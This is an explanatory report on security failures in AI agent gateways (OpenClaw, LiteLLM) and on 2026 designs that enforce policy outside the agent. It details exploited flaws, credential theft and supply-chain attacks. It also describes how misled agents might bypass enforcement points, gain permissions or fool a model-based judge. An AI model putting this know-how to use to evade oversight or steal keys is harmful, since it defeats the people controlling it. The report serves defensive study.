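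OpenClaw also changed how it stores tokens. Its Mac app used to put the shared token and password in the control page's web address, and the page saved the token in the browser. Since version 2026.3.7, released on 8 March, the page has kept the token only in memory for the current tab, according to Miggo's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp*. But a version of the original mistake returned. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), published in July, describes a feature that could send the gateway's credentials to an address on the local machine supplied by the model.

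Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The largest group, 121, concerned connections to the gateway, and included seven critical and 47 high-severity advisories. Across all the groups, they found that OpenClaw checked trust separately in each component and at each call, with no single boundary that every request had to cross. A repair in one place therefore left the others unchanged, which they suggest is why such flaws kept appearing.

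The number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking. OpenClaw counted 1,309 reports by 30 April and had closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that claimed to be critical. But a later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits also found the problem of lost permissions. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The flaws included permissions that did not carry over between the steps of a request. The auditors also recommended that long-running tasks recheck permissions, so that cancelling someone's access stops work already under way.

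### The browser bridge

Scopes offer no protection when a component doesn't require a token. OpenClaw can give the agent a browser inside the sandbox, and the rest of the system controls that browser through a small local server called a bridge. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28468* (2026) explains that the code that started the sandbox never connected the bridge to the gateway's login check, so the bridge accepted requests from any caller that could reach it.

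According to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker on the same machine could run code in the agent's browser and take cookies and session data from sites where the browser was logged in. The attacker might then be able to use those accounts without their passwords. The flaw affected versions starting with a test version of the release that fixed the token leak and ending before 2026.2.14.

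The bridge's missing login and the leaked token had different causes, but local-only listening contributed to both. A developer who assumes that only the owner's programs can reach a local server is less likely to notice that it has no login. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would have required the bridge to check every request from the moment it started.

### Exposed gateways and missing access control

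Some owners exposed their installations to the internet instead of having them listen only locally. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 publicly reachable installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a token. Censys found them by searching for control pages with either of the agent's two earlier names.

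Two months later, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports, Censys confirmed 63,070 live installations on 31 March, but the number had fallen sharply since a peak in February. Counts from different scanners are hard to compare because they use different methods and units. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses in February.

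These figures give some idea of how many gateways relied on their login alone to keep strangers out. They do not show how many people CVE-2026-25253 put at risk, because the vulnerability also affected gateways that listened only locally. An intruder could also take the keys for the owner's model provider if the gateway holds them.

Many agents lack even that login. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months in which the company's red team tested agents by attacking them, from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. Missing access control was the most common failure. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent and often extract them for use elsewhere.

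NVIDIA gives no counts, and most of the agents were connected to chat systems, so the ranking may not hold for other kinds of agents. The team also lists other recurring failures: tools that can run arbitrary code, unrestricted outgoing connections and secrets stored in readable form. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were significantly harder to test, which is a good reason to put access control first.

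A login alone would not have prevented OpenClaw's problem, because in January the login also governed the controls that came after it. NVIDIA addresses this more directly by also recommending that an agent's permissions match its user's and that a sandbox be unable to change its own configuration. OpenClaw now lets an administrator give guests a role whose new sessions always run in a sandbox, whatever the agent's usual setting. OpenClaw still recommends separate gateways, preferably on separate machines, for people who do not trust one another.

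## LiteLLM: one gateway holding every model key

OpenClaw's gateway usually serves one person, but a company may send the model calls of all its agents and applications through a single AI gateway. That gateway then holds the company's keys for every model provider it uses. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, is widely used. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, the cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in roughly a third of the cloud environments it has data on. During 2026, attackers exploited several flaws in LiteLLM and twice published malicious versions of it.

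### Why companies centralise model access

Without a gateway, every application needs its own key for each model provider and its own code for calling that provider. LiteLLM replaces this with one interface to more than 100 providers. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, companies usually adopt it to change providers without rewriting their applications, spread traffic across several models, and manage keys and costs in one place.

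A typical call goes through the gateway like this:

1. An application sends its request with a virtual key, which the gateway issued and which no model provider would accept.
2. The gateway looks up the virtual key and checks which models its holder may use and how much of the budget is left.
3. Guardrails, which are filters on prompts and replies, inspect the request, for example for personal data.
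4. The gateway chooses a provider, attaches the company's real key for that provider and sends the request on.
5. When the reply comes back, the gateway records the use and its cost and passes the reply to the application.

LiteLLM can also stand between agents and their MCP servers, and control which agents may use which tools.

This arrangement has security benefits. Developers who never see a provider's key cannot leak it, and the company can cancel one team's virtual key without disturbing the others. A spending limit caps the bill if someone steals a virtual key. Investigators have one log to read instead of dozens.

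The drawback is that an intruder also needs to break into only one place. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that a LiteLLM gateway can hold the keys for every provider it routes to, run with permissions in the company's cloud account and connect to internal services through MCP. One feature can also expose data handled by another on the same server. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom guardrails caused the gateway to copy callers' keys, in readable form, into its spending logs and monitoring records. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could have read them.

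### The master key's two jobs

LiteLLM's master key is its administrator credential. Anyone who has it can read every provider key stored on the server, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), and an administrator can also see every prompt and reply that passes through the gateway. A thief with only the provider keys can run models at the victim's expense. In Wiz's tests, an administrator could also obtain the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway, though nobody has reported this happening in a real deployment.

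An administrator can change virtual keys, budgets, guardrails and tool permissions, so theft of the master key can make all of these controls fail together.

Setting the master key also turned on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without one gave every caller full administrative rights. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, and it is easy to miss for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave: the gateway still works for every application that uses it, so nobody complains.

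### How many gateways were open

In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Of these, 294 (9.6%) accepted the example master key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. Of those 294, 103 were using the example key, and the other 191 had no key set and would have accepted anything.

People who copy the example key and operators who never set a key need different fixes. A setup guide that generated a random key would help the first group, but the second needs a gateway that refuses to start without one. The Hacker News reports that the guide still contained the example key on 9 September, above a comment with instructions to replace it before any real use.

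Wiz's second scan, in August, found more than 85,000 instances, about 28 times as many. Wiz believes that most of these were test systems or honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers), so the two counts are not comparable. The percentage of August instances with weak keys would also have meant little, because researchers may deliberately give decoys weak keys. Some of February's 294 gateways may have been decoys too.

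There is no more recent figure, and the February scan could not detect gateways inside company networks, where any employee or agent that can reach a gateway that requires no key can use it.

Attackers do try these keys. *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, from the security company Zenity, examined attacks on LiteLLM's administrative functions and found that nearly all the requests carried either no key or a well-known default. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the company's sensors recorded almost 3,000 attempts from more than 20 internet addresses to steal a gateway's master key and provider keys.

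### Four flaws and the boundaries they crossed

Setting a strong master key closes the simplest route, but four flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 2026 let callers cross a boundary without it.

| Flaw | Boundary that failed | Who could cross it | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59822 | Between strangers and the connected tools | Anyone who could reach the gateway | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Between a caller's input and the key database | Anyone who could reach the gateway | 1.83.7 |
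| CVE-2026-35029 | Between ordinary users and administrators | Any logged-in user | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Between the gateway's users and the machine it runs on | Any logged-in user | 1.83.7 |

CVE-2026-59822 arose because a caller may present a credential that is meant for an outside tool and that LiteLLM cannot verify. If a credential failed LiteLLM's own check, the gateway could assume it belonged to the outside tool and let the request continue. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) explains that LiteLLM replaced the failed check with an empty identity. That identity should have had no rights, but LiteLLM placed no restrictions on it, so the caller could use the MCP tools behind the gateway. INCIBE's entry rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on the newer version of the standard severity scale.

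The fix narrowed this fallback but did not remove it. According to Corgea, LiteLLM now applies stricter conditions before treating an unfamiliar credential as one that belongs to another service. Some tools probably need the fallback, but any such fallback relies on the outside service to check the credential that the gateway did not.

CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' keys (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM to its Known Exploited*). Because the flaw was in the check itself, a caller did not need a valid key to reach it. An attacker could read and possibly change the database, which can contain both the virtual keys and the real provider keys.

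CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check in LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, write that the function for changing the gateway's configuration never checked the caller's role. Any logged-in user could change the running configuration, which could lead to taking over an administrator's account or running code on the server. Zenity showed that even a read-only account was enough. LiteLLM now restricts the function to administrators.

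No attacker in Zenity's traffic used a low-privilege key to exploit this weakness, possibly because so many gateways had no key or a default one. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because researchers who watch traffic from strangers are unlikely to see an employee, or someone with an employee's key, misuse a company's internal gateway.

CVE-2026-42271 was a flaw in the functions that let a user test an MCP server before saving it. A local MCP server is a program, so testing one means starting it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that any logged-in user could use these functions to run commands on the gateway's machine, and gives the flaw a severity of 8.7. Choosing which program a server starts is an administrative act, even if the user is only testing a configuration and never saves it. Wiz points out that any product that checks an MCP configuration by launching whatever program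 it names has the same weakness.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more 2026 flaws beyond these four. Together they let an ordinary user with the default low privileges gain administrator rights and then run code on the server. Obsidian rates the combination 9.9.

### Known attacks and federal deadlines

Two of the four flaws are in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Under CISA's Directive 22-01, each entry gives civilian federal agencies a date by which they must fix the problem or stop using the product.

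Attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-42208 in late April 2026, within days of its disclosure. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* records that CISA added it to its catalogue on 8 May, and GCVE (2026) reproduces the catalogue's deadline of 11 May. For CVE-2026-42271, NIST gives a listing date of 8 June and a deadline of 22 June.

The deadline may have been shorter because CVE-2026-42208 required no login. Version 1.83.7 fixed both flaws, so an agency that upgraded to meet the May deadline had fixed the second four weeks before CISA listed it.

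Exploiting CVE-2026-42271 required a login, but in some deployments callers could bypass it through CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in a web framework that LiteLLM uses. LiteLLM says the bypass required three specific conditions, and it fixed the problem in version 1.84.0 and in patches to some older versions. Where those conditions held, an attacker without a login could combine the two flaws to run commands on the machine. Wiz cites outside researchers who have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combined them.

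Microsoft (2026) investigated a LiteLLM gateway break-in that probably began with the same two flaws. The intruders stole provider keys, the master key and the database login from the running gateway. They used the database login to copy stored model settings and virtual keys, then installed cryptocurrency-mining software and left themselves a way back in. Installing the patched version would not have undone any of this, and the stolen keys would still have worked. Microsoft therefore advises companies to replace every credential associated with a compromised gateway, and to keep provider keys in a managed store instead of the gateway's process settings.

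Microsoft found similar aims behind attacks on two other kinds of AI infrastructure. Intruders modified RAGFlow, a system for searching documents with language models, to send them new provider keys as people entered them. A company that replaced its keys before removing this change would have given the intruders the replacements. In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, intruders probably exploited a login flaw to run their own workflow, then searched for secrets and mined cryptocurrency. The danger therefore comes as much from the access these products have as from the quality of LiteLLM's code.

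Obsidian demonstrated that a compromised gateway can also insert tool calls that a downstream agent such as Claude Code then carries out. If a second model reviews the agent's actions, a hostile gateway or outside service that routes model calls could interfere with requests to that reviewer too, provided they take the same route. A company that relies on such a reviewer has good reason to give it a separate connection and separate keys, and to enforce the most important limits in the harness.

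### Keeping management functions off the internet

Strangers could attack these gateways partly because operators had exposed them to the internet. Microsoft recommends never exposing an AI gateway's management interface directly, and protecting the gateway as a "Tier-0" store of secrets, the tier for a company's most critical systems.

Civilian federal agencies have had a related duty since June 2023, when CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 23-02. Once an agency discovers an exposed management interface, or CISA reports one to it, the agency has 14 days to take the interface off the public internet or put it behind a separate policy enforcement point. CISA wrote the directive for equipment such as routers and firewalls, so it may not cover an AI gateway.

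The separate enforcement point would still suit LiteLLM well. A missing master key, an empty identity and a faulty key check are all failures of LiteLLM's own login, and an enforcement point built from different software would be unlikely to share them. It would not stop a user who passes it legitimately and then exploits a missing role check in LiteLLM.

The main practical difficulty is that LiteLLM can receive management requests and model calls at the same network address. An operator who wants to block management requests but keep model calls open to outside applications needs a filter that can tell the two apart, which brings back some of the risks of in-band control.

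### Should an administrator be able to run code?

LiteLLM's maintainers and outside researchers mostly agree on what the flaws do but disagree about how much an administrator should be able to do. CVE-2026-59821 is the clearest example of this dispute.

LiteLLM lets privileged users write custom guardrails in Python. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package*, the function for testing a guardrail restricted what its code could do, but the functions for creating and updating one did not. A privileged user could therefore run code inside the gateway, with access to its secrets. Version 1.82.0 fixed the flaw, whose severity ratings vary widely.

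| Rated by | Score out of 10 | Privileges an attacker needs | Harm assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's maintainers | 2.1 (low) | High | Not directly comparable, because they used a newer scoring system |
| GitLab | 4.7 (medium) | High | Limited |
| Red Hat and NVD | 7.2 (Red Hat: "important") | High | Severe |

All of them agree that an attacker needs high privileges. GitLab and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* use the same version of the scoring system and make the same assumptions about how an attack would work. GitLab's score of 4.7 and Red Hat's 7.2 differ only because they make different assumptions about harm. Red Hat justifies its higher score by saying that running arbitrary code fully compromises the gateway and exposes any secrets it can read.

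The maintainers treat administrators as trusted. In their advisory on a similar flaw, which let administrators read files on the server, they described it as a "defense-in-depth issue", meaning a weakness in an extra layer of protection. LiteLLM's security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as a missing master key, as "explicitly not in scope". Its bug bounty pays for reports of attacks on its releases and of access without a login, but not for reports of logged-in users gaining extra rights.

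This position is fairly coherent, because LiteLLM deliberately lets administrators register local MCP servers, which the gateway then starts as programs on its own machine. Administrators can therefore run code by design, so the guardrail flaw gave a malicious administrator little new power. Even Wiz accepts that the feature its testers used to reach the cloud credentials arguably works as intended. That feature has no CVE number and no fix.

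Researchers object to the design itself. Wiz says CVE-2026-59821 allows code execution with the highest privileges inside the gateway's container. An administrator who manages a company's model budgets has no obvious need for that level of access or for the machine's cloud permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, one person could manage models and budgets while someone else who already maintains the server decides which programs it may start.

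The researchers have the stronger case, because becoming an administrator was easy on many gateways. A severity score falls when an attack requires high privileges, but on a gateway with no master key, every caller could have them. The maintainers acknowledge this in their advisory for CVE-2026-59821. Excluding set-up mistakes may be a fair way to decide which reports earn a bounty, but 191 of 3,074 sampled gateways were open, which suggests that the default was partly to blame.

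LiteLLM's fixes have also made its security depend more on a single credential, the master key. After CVE-2026-35029, the project restricted configuration changes to administrators, and it did the same for the MCP test functions. Both restrictions were necessary, since ordinary users should not have had these powers. But an attacker who obtains the master key can still run code.

### Two malicious releases

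An operator with a strong master key and an unreachable management interface still has to trust the LiteLLM software itself. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. PyPI (2026), the public index for Python packages, reports that a compromise of Trivy exposed an access token and that malicious releases of LiteLLM followed. The malware in these releases ran on installation and collected credentials and files. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff, dates the first release, version 1.82.7, to 24 March. Version 1.82.8 came soon after, and both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

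LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week and brought in the security companies Mandiant and Veria Labs for a forensic review. According to its *v1.83.0*, LiteLLM also rebuilt its release pipeline, the programs that turn source code into published packages. The new pipeline used isolated environments and short-lived credentials, which should have limited what an attacker could steal through a compromised tool.

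On 21 October, the rebuilt pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the cause to May, when the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool it used to run AI agents. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.

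*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports a total of three stolen GitHub tokens. The attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious code and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Wiz put downloads at about 49,000, although one machine can download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud logins gave access to.

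On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that parts of this account were inaccurate or incomplete, and the controls look much less independent in light of the completed investigation. Requiring one credential to submit a change and another to approve it follows Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, but the attacker reached both through a single unrevoked master key. Users couldn't detect the attack from the signature either, because the same pipeline built and signed the release.

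On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images, and by 15 November it had stopped using a stored signing key altogether. An attacker can no longer steal the key and use it elsewhere, but one who controls the pipeline could probably still get it to sign a malicious release. Preventing that depends more on who can change the pipeline and approve its output, and on revoking exposed keys promptly, than on how the signing key is stored.

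Wiz found that attackers often turn a fix for open-source AI software into a working attack as soon as the code is public. LiteLLM now releases fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry first, and publishes the code and the advisory later. The first fixes released this way will include some from Trail of Bits' completed review of LiteLLM's code. Organisations with access to the registry get time to upgrade before attackers can study the fix. Everyone else runs the vulnerable version in the meantime without knowing about the flaw, and an attacker who finds it independently would have longer to exploit it.

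## Designs that keep the policy authority out of the agent's reach

LiteLLM's gateway combined a company's rules, keys and administrative functions in one server. In several research designs from 2026, by contrast, the agent can only propose actions. A control plane that the agent cannot reach sets the rules, and separate enforcement points apply them to each action.

This arrangement combines central policy with distributed enforcement. An organisation can more easily review and correct rules kept in one place, and can keep them out of every agent's reach at once. The checks must be distributed because the agents act from many places.

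### A sidecar beside each agent

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose giving every agent a sidecar, a proxy that handles the agent's messages to other agents and its calls to outside services. The agents are in an untrusted zone, and the control plane is in a trusted zone inside the company. The control plane compiles the company's policies into rules and pushes them to the sidecars, along with labels for sensitive data, risk thresholds and a list of models approved for judging difficult cases.

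Suppose an assistant is booking a restaurant table, and its message to the booking service includes a medical condition it found in the user's calendar.

1. The sidecar already has its rules from the control plane. They let the assistant contact the booking service and restrict how it may share personal information.
2. The assistant sends its message, and the sidecar's gateway holds it.
3. A classifier looks at the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the risk. It sends clear cases, such as a forbidden destination, to an engine that applies fixed rules. This message needs judgement because a booking requires some personal details, so the classifier sends it to a semantic engine.
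4. The semantic engine collects the context, including the user's intent, the current task, the assistant's permissions and its recent actions, and compares the message with the policy.
5. The engine returns a decision to redact the medical condition. It could also have allowed the message, refused it or asked the user for approval.
6. The gateway removes the condition, sends the rest of the message and records the decision.

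The policy in this example follows contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A health application may need information about the condition, but a restaurant does not.

#### The debt to SANE and Ethane

The sidecar design adapts two earlier designs for company networks, SANE (2006) and Ethane (2007). SANE replaced a mixture of access lists, firewalls and address translation with a single protection layer. A central server made every access decision. The switches were trusted as little as possible and only enforced the permissions they received. Ethane extended central control to policy for a whole network and laid the foundation for software-defined networking. Tran and colleagues take two ideas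 from Ethane: compiling high-level policies into enforceable rules and making all traffic pass through an enforcement point.

Unlike in SANE, the sidecars in their design decide on individual requests themselves, without involving the control plane. This avoids contacting a central server for each action, but a sidecar that makes decisions needs more trust than a switch that only enforces them.

Tran and colleagues also borrow the idea of a network in which communication is off by default. An agent can send data only after a trusted authority grants it a capability that specifies the destination, data type and purpose. However, the control plane would derive each agent's capabilities from the role and trust level the agent declares when it registers. Unless someone verifies that declaration, the agent could influence its own permissions.

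#### The end-to-end argument

Tran and colleagues argue that the sidecar is compatible with the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark published in 1984. Network engineers might cite that argument to object that the sidecar puts too much intelligence into the network, since people often summarise it as "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues reply that the original claim is narrower and places a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. For controlling what an agent sends, the endpoint is the agent itself, and a manipulated agent cannot reliably block its own leaks. They conclude that a control outside the agent can do the whole job because it observes everything the agent sends.

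Tran and colleagues make a good case for moving enforcement out of the agent, but the claim that the network can handle all of it is too strong. The sidecar depends partly on the agent for the context it needs to judge a message. As they acknowledge, it also cannot control what an outside service does with the data afterwards. The service that receives a request is an endpoint too, and it may be the only place to check some conditions, such as whether a record has changed since someone approved an edit to it.

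### KedgeFlow's single-use permissions

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) includes a check of this kind in a design for agents that manage company infrastructure. The paper focuses on what can go wrong between approval and execution. An agent with permission to drain a test server (take it out of service) might use that permission on a production database. Two tasks might use the same permission at once. If a reply is lost, the agent might repeat a change that has already taken effect.

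KedgeFlow takes its division of labour from OpenFlow, a protocol that lets a central controller program network switches. A request to drain a server would go as follows:

1. The agent proposes an exact action, for example draining server 12 on condition that its record is still at version 40. The details of the proposal are then frozen.
2. The control plane checks the proposal against policy and evidence, such as monitoring data or a human review. A claim of approval that comes from the agent does not count.
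3. The control plane signs a grant for this caller, action, target and set of parameters, with an expiry time. Behind the grant is an allowance that works only once, and any replacement grant shares the same allowance.
4. The agent sends its request and the grant to the gateway, which verifies the signature, the caller's identity and every detail of the request.
5. The gateway marks the allowance as used in a shared store. It then obtains a credential for the target, which the agent never receives.
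6. The gateway checks that the policy still permits the action and sends the request.
7. The target drains the server only if the record is still at version 40. The gateway records the outcome, or records it as unknown if no reply arrives.

If the outcome is unknown, the allowance still counts as used, so the agent cannot try again on its own. Someone first has to check with the target whether the change happened, and any new attempt needs fresh approval.

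#### The two safety properties

He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can claim each allowance. The proof is short. A claim succeeds only if the store lists the allowance as unused, and the same indivisible step marks it as used, so a second claim must fail. The result requires three assumptions:

- Issuing, replacing and claiming a grant all update the same durable record in indivisible steps.
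- Nobody can return a used allowance to its earlier state.
- Every protected request needs a successful claim.

The second property links every request that the gateway sends to an approval. For each dispatch d, there is a proposal q, a grant G, a caller x, a claim c and a final authorisation a such that

Issued(q, G) ∧ Exact(G, q, x, d) ∧ Claim(c, b) ∧ Authorize(a, b) ∧ Dispatch(d, b) ∧ c ≺ a ≺ d.

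Here b identifies the grant, allowance and attempt that the last three events share, and ≺ means "comes before". The formula means that the control plane approved this exact request for this caller, and that the gateway claimed the allowance and rechecked its authority before sending anything. The property holds even if an attacker controls everything the agent proposes. It assumes that the issuer is trustworthy and independent of the agent, that the gateway can identify callers, that nobody can forge a grant or roll back the shared record, and that every governed route goes through these checks.

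Both properties concern permission to send a request, not its effects. If the control plane mistakenly issues two allowances for the same job, both will work. KedgeFlow also does not coordinate separate jobs. Suppose a service has three servers and needs two of them, and two agents each get permission to drain a different one. Each approval is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the service one server short. Preventing this would require shared reservations, which He and Yu have not built.

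#### What He and Yu tested

He and Yu built the gateway and the shared store. In 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances, one succeeded for each allowance. When 32 calls reached the gateway with the same grant, the target changed only once. A retry after a lost reply made no further change, and the gateway refused altered requests without using up the allowance. All 58 tests passed, including one that covered twelve attack scenarios.

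These results show that the mechanism follows its specification on one workstation. The target was a mock, scripts simulated the approval process and the misled agent, and He and Yu did not test crashes. They also did not measure overhead or throughput, so the extra steps' effect on performance is unknown.

### Two other divisions of authority

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes four trust zones. The planner zone contains the model and is untrusted. The context zone supplies identities, approved policies and evidence such as change tickets. The governance zone uses fixed rules to decide on each action, and the execution zone contains the tools and the systems for human approval. As in Claude Code, deny rules take priority, followed by rules that require review and then allow rules. Actions that match no rule or lack the required evidence go to a person.

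*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates one plane that makes policy decisions from four that enforce them: network, identity, endpoint and data. Tallam calls the deciding plane the reasoning plane, although it contains a policy program and not the agent's model. Tallam argues for a single decision because four separate ones can each be correct and still permit something nobody authorised. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to send an outside email, but doing both in one session could leak the document. The reasoning plane keeps a history of the session to catch such combinations. It also tracks delegation, and an agent acting for another agent gets only the permissions that every party in the chain holds.

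| Design | Who writes policy | What decides | What enforces | Where the target credentials lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | The company, in the control plane | The sidecar | The sidecar | Not specified |
| KedgeFlow | Policy administrators, in the control plane | The control plane, with a recheck at the gateway | The gateway and the target | With the gateway |
| VeriWeave Govern | Policy owners, in a versioned store | The governance service | Tools that act only on its decision | Not specified |
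| Five planes | Security and platform teams | The reasoning plane | The four other planes | The identity plane issues limited, short-lived ones |

The last column matters most if the agent finds another way to reach a target. Under KedgeFlow, the agent would arrive without a usable credential, whereas a misled agent under the five-plane design could still hold one, though only briefly and for a limited set of actions.

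### A commercial equivalent

AWS sells a similar arrangement, which *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* announced on 3 March 2026. Security and compliance teams write the policies, and a gateway between the agent and its tools applies them without any change to the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that once a policy is attached, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits, and a prohibition overrides any permission. The gateway also omits from the model's tool list any tool that the policy would always refuse.

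Some of the facts behind a decision come from sources the model cannot change. In AWS's example of a bulk discount, the customer's status comes from a login token, while the order size comes from the model's tool call. The rule has to limit the order size because a misled model could supply any value.

Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft it in Cedar, AWS's policy language. A mathematical analysis then checks for mistakes, such as a rule that permits everything. It can also show whether an edit loosens the policy, which is easy to misjudge. In one of AWS's examples, adding a condition to an exception looks stricter but allows orders that the old rule blocked. The analysis cannot determine which version the administrator wanted.

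AWS also lets customers try out a policy in a log-only mode, which records what the policy would have decided but doesn't block anything. If a company forgets to activate the policy, violations will be logged but still go through.

### How much has been tested

| Design | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | A proposal, with no implementation | Everything about its performance |
| KedgeFlow | Working gateway and store, 58 tests | Real targets, live models, overhead |
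| VeriWeave Govern | Working service, 60,000 synthetic cases and 150 reviewed by people | Real deployments |
| Five planes | Working policy core, with simulated agents and enforcement planes | The complete system |
| AgentCore policy | A product on sale since March 2026 | Published results against attacks |

Deciding on a request seems to take little time. Tallam measured an average of about 5 to 15 microseconds for the policy core alone. VeriWeave's service averaged about 10 milliseconds, including evidence checks and writing the audit record. Both are short compared with a model's response time, but the figures cover different work, and a complete five-plane system would be slower.

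In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much protection an external policy adds. Their control plane decides on each request, and a gateway attaches credentials only after approval. They added the control plane's layers one at a time and measured the share of synthetic attacks that each version stopped, averaged over ten sets of requests.

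| Controls | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions based on the user's role | 70.5% | 0% |
| The same, plus a ban on reaching another customer's data | 74.3% | 0% |
| External policy and risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| External policy with checks on credentials, on the worker program or on both | 77.5% | 4.3% |

More than half of the external policy's gain over role permissions came from separating customers' data, which an ordinary access list can do. The final checks added less than a percentage point, but they stopped forged credentials that had passed every other rule. Ali and colleagues designed both the attacks and the policy, so the exact percentages would not hold in a real system.

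Ali and colleagues also built a gateway for AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues used for CaMeL. The gateway allowed messages and payments only to destinations that the user had named or that were in the organisation's directory, and it allowed risky actions such as deletion only if the user's request mentioned them. It blocked 523 of the 588 attacks that needed an action with side effects (88.9%) and allowed every step of 91 of the 97 legitimate tasks. The test replayed recorded tool calls, so it does not show how a live model would respond to a refusal.

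The gateway blocked over 99% of the attacks in the banking and office tasks but only 65.8% in the travel tasks, where attackers wanted things, such as a hotel review, that involve no suspicious destination. Five of the six tasks that the gateway disrupted required the agent to invite someone whose address appeared only on a web page. An organisation could add such addresses to its directory, but Ali and colleagues warn that a misled agent might then try to get an attacker's address added. The directory would in effect be part of the control plane and need the same protection.

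### Routes that avoid the enforcement point

All these designs depend on the agent's actions passing through a check. According to He and Yu, a company must find and restrict every other route to a protected target, including direct programming interfaces, command shells, remote sessions, tokens passed on to subagents and administrators' own tools. They add that a gateway listening only on the local machine does not close these routes, as OpenClaw's users learned. He and Yu tried to reach their mock target by three direct routes and failed each time, but they do not claim to have covered every route in a real company.

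Configuring servers to accept connections only from the gateway is more reliable than trying to make the agent always use the gateway. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy that does this job between agents and MCP servers. The servers accept connections only from the proxy's own cryptographic identity, so an agent that knew a server's address still couldn't connect to it directly. The company must control the server's settings, which may not be possible for an outside service.

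Local actions need a different solution because commands that an agent runs in a shell can bypass checks on its tool calls. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces policy in the operating system's kernel, where all programs must request access to files and the network. This added 1.9% to 8.4% overhead and caught violations on indirect paths that tool-call checks missed. However, ActPlane lets agents declare policies themselves, so a company that wants to keep policy authority out of the agent's reach would need to set the most important rules separately.

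AWS's guarantee covers only tool traffic that goes through its gateway. A company that also gives the agent a shell and separate credentials would have to control those by other means. Tallam's design is also limited, because it needs the agent's software to pause for checks at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. Most agent software can pause just before a tool call, but little of it exposes the plan, where Tallam expects the most valuable check to be.

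### When a model has to judge

Fixed rules cannot settle every case. In Ali et al.'s tests, one successful attack sent a phishing link to a real colleague. The recipient was acceptable and only the message was harmful, so stopping the attack would have required judging the message's content. If a language model does the judging, the text it reads may mislead it too.

Tran and colleagues reply that a separate semantic engine is harder to compromise than the agent's own reasoning, but they concede that an attacker could distort the context the agent supplies to get a forbidden action approved. Their design adds to this risk unnecessarily because the classifier sends each request to either the fixed rules or the semantic engine. If every request went through the fixed rules first, the semantic engine could approve only actions those rules allowed, even if the context were distorted.

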